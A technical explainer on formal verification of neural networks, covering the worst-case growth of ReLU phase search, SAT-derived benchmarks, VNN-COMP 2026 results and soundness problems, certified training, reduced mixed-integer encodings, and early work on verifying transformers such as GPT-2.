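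These results concern the worst case over all networks, and many families of networks are easier, such as those with few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron changes phase along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Fifty neurons therefore have at most 1,276 possible phase patterns, far fewer than 2^50. This limit doesn't apply to the 3-SAT networks, which have one input per variable.

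In a deeper network, each layer can further divide the pieces of the input space left by the layer before it. The aircraft networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. One such layer can cut a piece into at most about 2.4 million parts, so six layers allow at most about 10^38 patterns, compared with 10^90 for 300 independent neurons. That is still far too many to list, although Reluplex had to explore only a tiny fraction of them. However, Katz and colleagues report that the 2^n growth does occur in practice when a SAT solver simply enumerates the phases, and that this method works only for very small networks.

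Special structure can also make a network easier to verify. For example, fast dedicated algorithms exist for "two-level lattice" networks. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of such networks with two inputs, and α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled all 32 queries without a dedicated algorithm.

### Testing verifiers on random formulas

The networks built from 3-SAT are hard for a verifier because the triangle relaxation rules out very little. For the neuron ReLU(2x − 1), the input z = 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the top edge of the triangle is (z + 1)/2, which equals x. The relaxation therefore allows x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for every x. With all inputs at 1/2, y1 = c and y2 = 0 are feasible in the linear program if every clause has two or more literals, so the linear program can't close the root node for any such formula.

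In the formula without q, suppose the verifier makes the neuron ReLU(2r − 1) active. The term for r becomes 1 − r, so y2 ≤ 0 forces r = 1. The clause (¬r ∨ s) then forces s = 1, which violates (¬r ∨ ¬s), so the linear program has no solution. A SAT solver reaches the same conflict by unit propagation. More generally, if unit propagation finds no conflict, every remaining clause has at least two undecided literals, and setting those inputs to 1/2 satisfies the clause in the linear program. On these networks, the linear program therefore closes exactly the same branches as unit propagation, but takes much longer.

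The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses networks of this kind. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Half are satisfiable. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can be used to detect verifiers that give wrong ones. The time limit averages about 100 seconds per query.

| Tool | Proven, of 50 | Counterexamples, of 50 | Wrong answers |
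|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |

The table omits Agate, whose counterexamples were invalid because of a software bug. ACT, NNV, n2v and SobolBox found nearly every counterexample but proved at most one property each. SobolBox works mainly by sampling and local search. A verifier can show that a formula is satisfiable with a lucky guess, but it must close every branch to show that a formula is unsatisfiable.

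SuperSimple computes bounds but never splits, so it shouldn't be able to prove anything about networks of this form. Its 31 reported proofs may come from rounding errors. The true minimum of y2 is exactly 0, so an error that raises the computed minimum slightly above 0 would look like a proof. The same error would occur on satisfiable formulas, which would be consistent with the 14 wrong answers.

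Four tools solved the whole benchmark, but its formulas are probably not very hard. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and modern SAT solvers solve such formulas with 100 variables in well under a second. The benchmark may not contain a formula of that size and ratio, because a fully connected network for 100 variables and 430 clauses would have about 65,000 parameters, and Ladner and colleagues give 35,000 as the maximum. The largest formulas therefore probably have few clauses and many solutions.

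### How quickly the work grows

The table shows how long a search would take if it had to visit every leaf. A rate of 1,000 leaves per second is realistic for β-CROWN on a GPU.

| Unstable neurons | Leaves | At 1,000 per second | At 1,000,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | 13 days |
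| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36,000 years | 36 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 million years | 37,000 years |

Since 2^10 is 1,024, a verifier that searches the full tree can handle only ten more unstable neurons in the same time if it runs a thousand times faster. Real searches close most branches early, so they can handle far more unstable neurons than a full search could. But pruning has to improve as networks grow. If a verifier could avoid splitting on nine out of ten unstable neurons, its search tree would still have up to 2^30 leaves for a network with 300 unstable neurons, and up to 2^50 for one with 500.

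The number of unstable neurons depends on how far each z can move. In the first layer, z can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose z values at the original input are spread evenly between −5 and 5. If each z can move by 0.5, about 10 neurons can cross zero. If ε doubles, about 20 can, which squares the maximum number of patterns, from about a thousand to about a million.

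A wider layer contains more neurons that could be unstable and adds terms to every sum in the next layer, so those sums can vary over a wider range. Each additional layer also adds neurons, and relaxation errors build up with depth, so more of the stable neurons appear unstable.

The number of unstable neurons can change even when the function does not. Take a stable neuron whose z always lies between 0.5 and 3. For every such z,

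z = 1.5 + ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z)

Replacing the neuron with these two ReLUs leaves the network's output unchanged, but both new neurons are unstable. At z = 1.5, the triangle relaxation now allows any value from 0.9 to 2.1 instead of only 1.5.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen use the same general idea in Relusplitter, a program that makes stable neurons unstable to create harder benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 120 queries from this source, some on the original networks and some on versions with added neurons. NeuralSAT settled 108 and PyRAT 94, while α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120.

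The work per branch also increases with network size, though more slowly than the number of branches. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, so each pass of bound propagation through those weights takes about four times as long. In the worst case, adding just two unstable neurons would quadruple the total time. Learned clauses can also become less effective in a larger network. If a branch fails only after more decisions, its clause tends to contain more literals, which means it rules out a smaller share of the patterns.

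### Training networks that are easier to verify

Speeding up the verifier has a limited effect on exponential growth, so another approach is to train networks with fewer unstable neurons. The training program can compute l and u for each neuron and add a penalty when l is negative and u is positive. This pushes the neuron's range towards one side of zero. Too strong a penalty makes the network nearly linear over each input region, which limits what it can learn. Jia and Rinard's penalty on counting thresholds, a similar idea for binarized networks, reduced accuracy on MNIST by 2.6 percentage points.

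Certified training uses the bounds more directly, by adjusting the weights to increase the lowest margin that interval arithmetic allows within distance ε of each training image. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds when many neurons are unstable, so certified training should also favour stable neurons. Interval bounds alone restrict the network too much, so the MTL-IBP method combines this objective with training on attacked images.

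Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
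| CIFAR10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR10 with ε = 2/255, the wider network is more accurate, but α,β-CROWN timed out on more than twice as many queries and proved robustness for fewer images. The wider network may still be more robust, but verification is too slow here to show whether it is. If every image whose query timed out were robust, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of images, compared with 72.6% for the normal network.

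Far fewer queries timed out at ε = 8/255, although a larger ε usually makes more neurons unstable. The training probably offset this, since it also used the larger ε. Many of these queries also had counterexamples, which are often quick to find. About 20% of the test images were classified correctly by the normal network but had a counterexample, compared with 11% at ε = 2/255.

The network trained at the larger ε was 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. This drop reflects both resisting larger changes and being easier to verify, and the benchmark has no ordinarily trained network that would help separate the two effects.

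Some queries are also hard on networks with certified training. Kaulen selected 60 of these for the competition, ten per network, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN settled 38, vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

### Using fewer binary variables

A mixed-integer program normally has one binary variable δ for each unstable neuron. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some neurons in the last hidden layer don't need one. Suppose the program minimises y = h1 − h2, where h1 and h2 are the outputs of two ReLU neurons and z1 is the input to the first. A smaller h1 makes y smaller, so the solver lowers h1 until it reaches one of the constraints h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1. This gives exactly max(0, z1) without a binary variable. The second neuron still needs one, because a larger h2 also makes y smaller and the solver would otherwise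 raise h2 above its true value.

Only neurons with negative weights need a binary variable when the program minimises an output, and only those with positive weights need one when it maximises the output. In the running example, y = h1 + h2, so finding the maximum takes two binary variables and finding the minimum takes none.

To bound a neuron from both sides, the solver needs both a minimum and a maximum. With 20 unstable neurons in the layer before it, the number of cases depends on how the signs divide:

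| Positive weights | Negative weights | Cases for both bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,577 |
| 15 | 5 | 32,800 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,048 |

Xu and colleagues prove that the worst case is least severe when the numbers of positive and negative weights are equal or differ by one. They suggest that designers could use this result to build networks that are easier to verify.

The saving doesn't extend directly to earlier layers. A neuron there usually affects the output along several paths, some raising it and others lowering it, so we can't tell in advance whether the solver will push the neuron's value up or down. Xu and colleagues prove, assuming P ≠ NP, that these neurons still need one binary variable each in their encoding. With three hidden layers of 20 unstable neurons each, the number of binary variables would fall only from 60 to about 50.

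The verifier LayerABS reduces the number of binary variables by going through the network one layer at a time. To bound a neuron in a middle layer, it treats that neuron as the output. The layer before it temporarily becomes the last hidden layer and needs about half as many binary variables. The tighter bounds then show that some neurons in later layers are stable, and those need no variable.

Xu and colleagues report that the new encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard mixed-integer program. LayerABS took up to 58.3% less time than the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify and up to 66.7% less than β-CROWN. These are the best results rather than averages. Removing a single unstable neuron can halve the time, which is a larger saving than the encoding's 34.4%. The triangle relaxation may explain why the encoding's gain is so small. It is already exact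 for a neuron that the solver pushes downwards, so a good solver rarely splits on such a neuron even if it has a binary variable.

The 3-SAT networks show why we can't eliminate every binary variable. Their two outputs can be combined into one that adds up ReLU(1 − sum of literals) for every clause and x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable. The minimum of this output is 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. The clause neurons need no binary variables because their weights are positive, but each neuron ReLU(2x − 1) has a negative weight and needs one. The program therefore has one binary variable for each Boolean variable in the original formula.

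## What sizes of network have been verified

The network that Pulina and Tacchella checked in 2010 had three hidden neurons, and the aircraft networks that Reluplex verified in 2017 had 300 each. Early results like these gave solver-based verification a reputation for working only on small networks, but that reputation is out of date if size means the number of parameters. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which combines clause learning with fast bounds, proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, though, since NeuralSAT settled none of the 80 queries about a network listed with 275 parameters.

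### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same queries, using rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other three used 64 virtual cores and no GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. For the 186 aircraft queries, this leaves 116 seconds each.

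A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for no answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries between them, so a tool could score at most 2,400. The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top five tools and SuperSimple.

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries settled | Answers marked wrong |
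|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. NeuralSAT is the only entrant whose description mentions CDCL. It came fourth, but that is weak evidence about clause learning because the competition compares whole programs. NeuralSAT also computes bounds on a GPU, and α,β-CROWN also learns linear cuts from failed branches. NeuralSAT was also penalized for 94 answers marked wrong. If it had left those queries unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866, enough for third place.

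SuperSimple computes bounds but never splits, so its results give a rough idea of how much the search contributes. It finds counterexamples with a gradient-based attack. It settled 46% of the queries, but only 544 of its answers were proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of that gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

A year earlier, NeuralSAT came second of seven tools, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The scoring was the same, but the regular track had only 16 benchmarks, so the two years' scores aren't comparable. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that is accurate, NeuralSAT fell two places because its rivals, the benchmarks and the checks on answers had changed. One of those rivals, vibecheck,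 didn't exist in 2025. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

The α,β-CROWN team helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, but this doesn't appear to have given the verifier an advantage. It averaged 92 on those seven and scored 100 on each of the other seventeen.

### Results by benchmark

"Best" in this table is the highest share of queries that any tool settled, excluding one doubtful result on the vision transformers. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary.

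| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Queries | Best | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | collision-avoidance rules | 186 | 100% | 98.4% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | stability of a simulated drone | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | limit on the output | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | image shows a car at the requested distance | 21 | 95.2% | 76.2% |
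| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | local robustness | 200 | 80.0% | 68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | local robustness | 200 | 89.0% | 68.0% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | robustness to changes in chosen pixels | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | local robustness | 200 | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| Certified training | not listed | 3,072 or more | local robustness | 60 | 63.3% | 33.3% |

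Verifiers have become much faster on the aircraft networks. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186 queries. The first 45 queries in the results appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex needed 110 hours for 41 of these proofs, while PyRAT completed each of the 45 in under three seconds, excluding startup time. Hardware improvements over those nine years explain only part of this speedup, which is a factor of thousands.

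The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the proposers selected the queries in different ways. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN could prove robust without splitting. For the certified-training set, they included queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. A verifier that scores 80% on the CIFAR100 benchmark would therefore score higher on ordinary test images.

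### Why the parameter count misleads

VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014. The 18 verification queries on it range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each three pixels wide and three high, at every position of a 224 by 224 image, which gives about 3.2 million neurons. Only nine filter positions cover any given pixel, so changing one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of these neurons and leaves the other 99.98% fixed. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers, but the verifier of a one-pixel query still starts from a tiny set of inputs.

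NeuralSAT's 15 proofs show that a verifier with clause learning can load a network of this size and compute useful bounds for it, but not that it can search through millions of unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 queries needed any splitting.

The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters and five inputs: a distance and four numbers that control the scenery. With so few inputs, splitting the input range can work well even on a very large network.

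LSNC-ReLU, the opposite case, concerns a controller for a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Researchers use a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state, somewhat like an energy. If V falls at every step, the drone approaches its resting state. In each query, the verifier checks whether this condition can fail for a state with V between two given values. These states fill a region, whereas a robustness query covers only images close to a given one. The verifier also has to compare V before and after a step, and the difference can be small.

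Eight tools entered this benchmark, where the time limit averaged 27 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 68 properties and found 12 counterexamples. The other six tools proved no properties, but NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

### Unstable neurons, input range and margin

Three other quantities are better indicators of difficulty: the number of unstable neurons, the size of the input range, and the margin by which the property holds. The two-neuron example shows the effect of each. Its output is y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the query is whether y can reach a given threshold. The weights are the same in every row, and the last column gives the number of linear programs in a search that splits on phases and uses the triangle relaxation.

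| Input range | Threshold | True maximum of y | Unstable neurons | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| x1 in [0.3, 0.7], x2 in [−0.2, 0.2] | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the margin is wide, and y can reach at most 3 under the relaxation, so the verifier can rule out 3.5 without splitting. In the second row, the threshold lies between the true maximum and the relaxed one, so the verifier has to search. In the third row, the margin is only 0.1, but both neurons are always active on the smaller box, so one linear program gives the exact answer.

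None of the three is enough on its own. A query with thousands of unstable neurons can be easy if the margin is wide, and the number of unstable neurons depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are. The competition's overview of its benchmarks lists parameters and inputs, but not unstable neurons or margins. A fairer claim about scale would include the network, the input set and the time limit, for example "79% to 80% of a filtered set of CIFAR100 queries within 100 seconds each".

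### Answers marked wrong

Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 came from safeNLP and eight from SoundnessBench. The safeNLP networks have only 128 hidden neurons and sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the points for those versions, and asked whether the network puts every point in the box in the right class.

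The organisers' published totals combine "proven" results that a valid counterexample refutes with claimed counterexamples that are missing or invalid, so some of the 86 failures may not be false proofs.

Rounding may explain some of them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. Suppose the property to verify for the two-neuron network is that y stays below 2.00005. The property holds, because the maximum of y on the square is 2. But the input x1 = 1.00005, just outside the square, gives y = 2.0001. With a tolerance on the inputs, the organisers would accept this as a counterexample and also accept another tool's proof that none exists.

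In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly, but still allowed an error of up to 0.0001 in the output. They checked the output by running the counterexample through a fixed version of standard software. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which misses 2.00005 by only 0.00005, so a tool that returned it would get full points. The organisers wouldn't use such a borderline case to penalise a tool that had proven the property. The software also rounds its numbers, so an answer very close to the limit can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

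NeuralSAT's listed version predates this change, so some of its counterexamples may have failed the stricter check on inputs. The program nnenum also gave 54 of its 58 wrong answers on this benchmark. The same explanation would fit, but Ladner and colleagues don't give a cause for either tool.

### Hidden counterexamples

On most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, an incorrect "proven" result earns 10 points, the same as a correct one.

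SoundnessBench is designed to expose false proofs. It includes networks with counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks rarely find. A tool that relies on an attack to find violations will probably miss them, and if its bounds are faulty, it may then report a proof. The SAT ReLU benchmark uses random formulas for the same purpose.

| Tool | Proven | Counterexamples found | Marked wrong | Unanswered, of 60 |
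|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it also made no false claims, as expected of a sound verifier that can't settle a query. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers to vibecheck's 53 but scored lower, because the penalty for its one error equalled the points for 15 correct answers.

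The organisers scored even this benchmark by comparing tools. They say they will explore using known answers as ground truth in future competitions.

### When a false "proven" can go unnoticed

ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, α,β-CROWN for 123, vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70. No tool reported a valid counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT got full points.

There are reasons to doubt this result. On CIFAR100, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so for the result to be right, ACT would have to be far better at transformers than at simpler networks. ACT also had seven answers marked wrong on a benchmark of distorted digits and three on the aircraft networks. Most importantly, the transformer benchmark's proposers had removed almost every image for which a strong attack, restarted 1,000 times, could find a counterexample, so a program that answered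 "proven" to every query without looking at the network would probably also have scored 200 out of 200. The proposers warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

ACT's answers may well be correct for most or all of the 200 properties, but the competition provides no evidence that ACT proved them. ACT's result also lowered the other tools' scores. For example, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned 61.5 points instead of 100.

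SobolBox is a clearer case, because its developer describes its "unsat" answers as unsound. The program samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports "unsat" if it finds no output that breaks the property. This is testing, yet the organisers credited it with 204 proven properties, including 115 on the aircraft networks, and it got the full 100 points on two benchmarks. Two of its answers were marked wrong on the image generator, where other tools produced counterexamples.

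Proofs that a separate program can check, such as those PICID produces, would settle these doubts. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers as a longer-term goal.

### Why transformers are harder

Large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers, and updates each list with information from the others. In language models, a token is a word or part of a word. In the step called self-attention, the network multiplies the lists for pairs of tokens to get scores, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to form an average.

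The multiplication causes a problem that ReLU networks don't have. Both factors vary with the input, so the score is not a linear function of the input, and no finite set of phases makes it linear. Suppose the network computes u·v, with u and v each between 0 and 1. At u = v = 0.5 the product is 0.25, but the tightest linear bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Halving the range of u reduces the largest gap between the bounds from 0.5 to 0.25, and halving it again reduces the gap to 0.125. The gap never reaches zero, whereas fixing a ReLU's phase removes that neuron's error completely.

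α,β-CROWN can split the ranges of such nonlinear operations as well as ReLU phases. Others work on better bounds for the products. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN adjusts the lower line of each ReLU.

Verifying transformers can also be much harder, in theory, than verifying ReLU networks. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* is about whether any input makes a given transformer produce a particular result. This question is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. It becomes decidable, but remains difficult, when each number has a fixed number of bits, as in a real computer. The undecidability result therefore doesn't rule out verifying a real model, but the phase-splitting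 argument for completeness no longer applies.

The competition's two vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, three attention heads each, and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly. The proposers shrank them and replaced one standard component, layer normalization, to make verification feasible. In each query, every colour value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsettled after 100 seconds each.

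### What researchers have proven about language models

Most work on text models uses bounds without a complete search. *NLP Verification* (2024) groups earlier methods into interval arithmetic, zonotopes, and randomised smoothing, which gives statistical guarantees. Zonotopes give much tighter bounds than intervals, so they work on deeper networks.

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. In the two-neuron example, x1 and x2 are themselves such factors, so z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 keep their link to the inputs. Each unstable ReLU adds a new factor e for its error:

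h1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·e1
h2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e2

The sum is y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, which is at most 3. The triangle relaxation gives the same bound, while intervals give 4. Adding and scaling zonotopes is fast, and zonotopes can also enclose the products and exponentials in self-attention, with more error factors.

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify the fairness and robustness of transformer text models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the zonotope methods in CORA to language models and notes that scaling verifiers to large networks usually means giving up completeness.

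The largest language model among these results is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The method computes how the output responds to small changes at the original prompt, then builds a zonotope that should also cover the remaining error. It certified 20 of 50 prompts for changes within a radius of 0.002.

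This result is weaker than the proofs for ReLU networks. The method multiplies its error allowance by a safety factor, which had to be raised because some certificates were unsound. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the prompts. With a factor of 2.0, the tests found no unsound certificate among 450 combinations of input and radius, 150 of them for GPT-2. These tests are good evidence, but a different prompt could need a larger factor.

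The property is also narrow. A change of 0.002 in the numbers that represent a word is probably too small to turn it into another word, so the certificate doesn't cover rephrased prompts. It covers the model's choice of one token, and an answer takes hundreds of such choices. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

Proving a statement about every possible prompt would need another approach. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A verifier can avoid this only if the set of prompts has a compact description it can reason about, such as a grammar.

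### SAT solvers and transformers

No published work appears to have used a SAT solver to prove a property of a complete GPT-style model. The closest result in the competition is NeuralSAT's 63 proofs on the vision transformers. NeuralSAT learns clauses, but its bounds may have contributed more to those proofs than clause learning did. GPT-2 also has at least 1,600 times as many parameters as those transformers.

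NeuralSAT's developers are approaching large models by computing bounds. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose possible values. The title therefore describes a way to compute bounds, which a SAT-based search could use but doesn't require.

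Other researchers verify only part of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts a circuit, the part of a transformer that carries out one task, and restricts it to a finite set of inputs and candidate answers. A solver can then check, for example, whether a simplified description of the circuit always gives the same result as the circuit, or whether a connection is necessary. The proof covers only that circuit on those inputs.

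*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a small language for computations that transformers can express. The method translates each program into a form that existing model checkers accept. These checkers use SMT solvers, so the proof again uses clause learning. However, the verified programs are short, and applying the result to a trained model would also require a proof that the model computes the same function.
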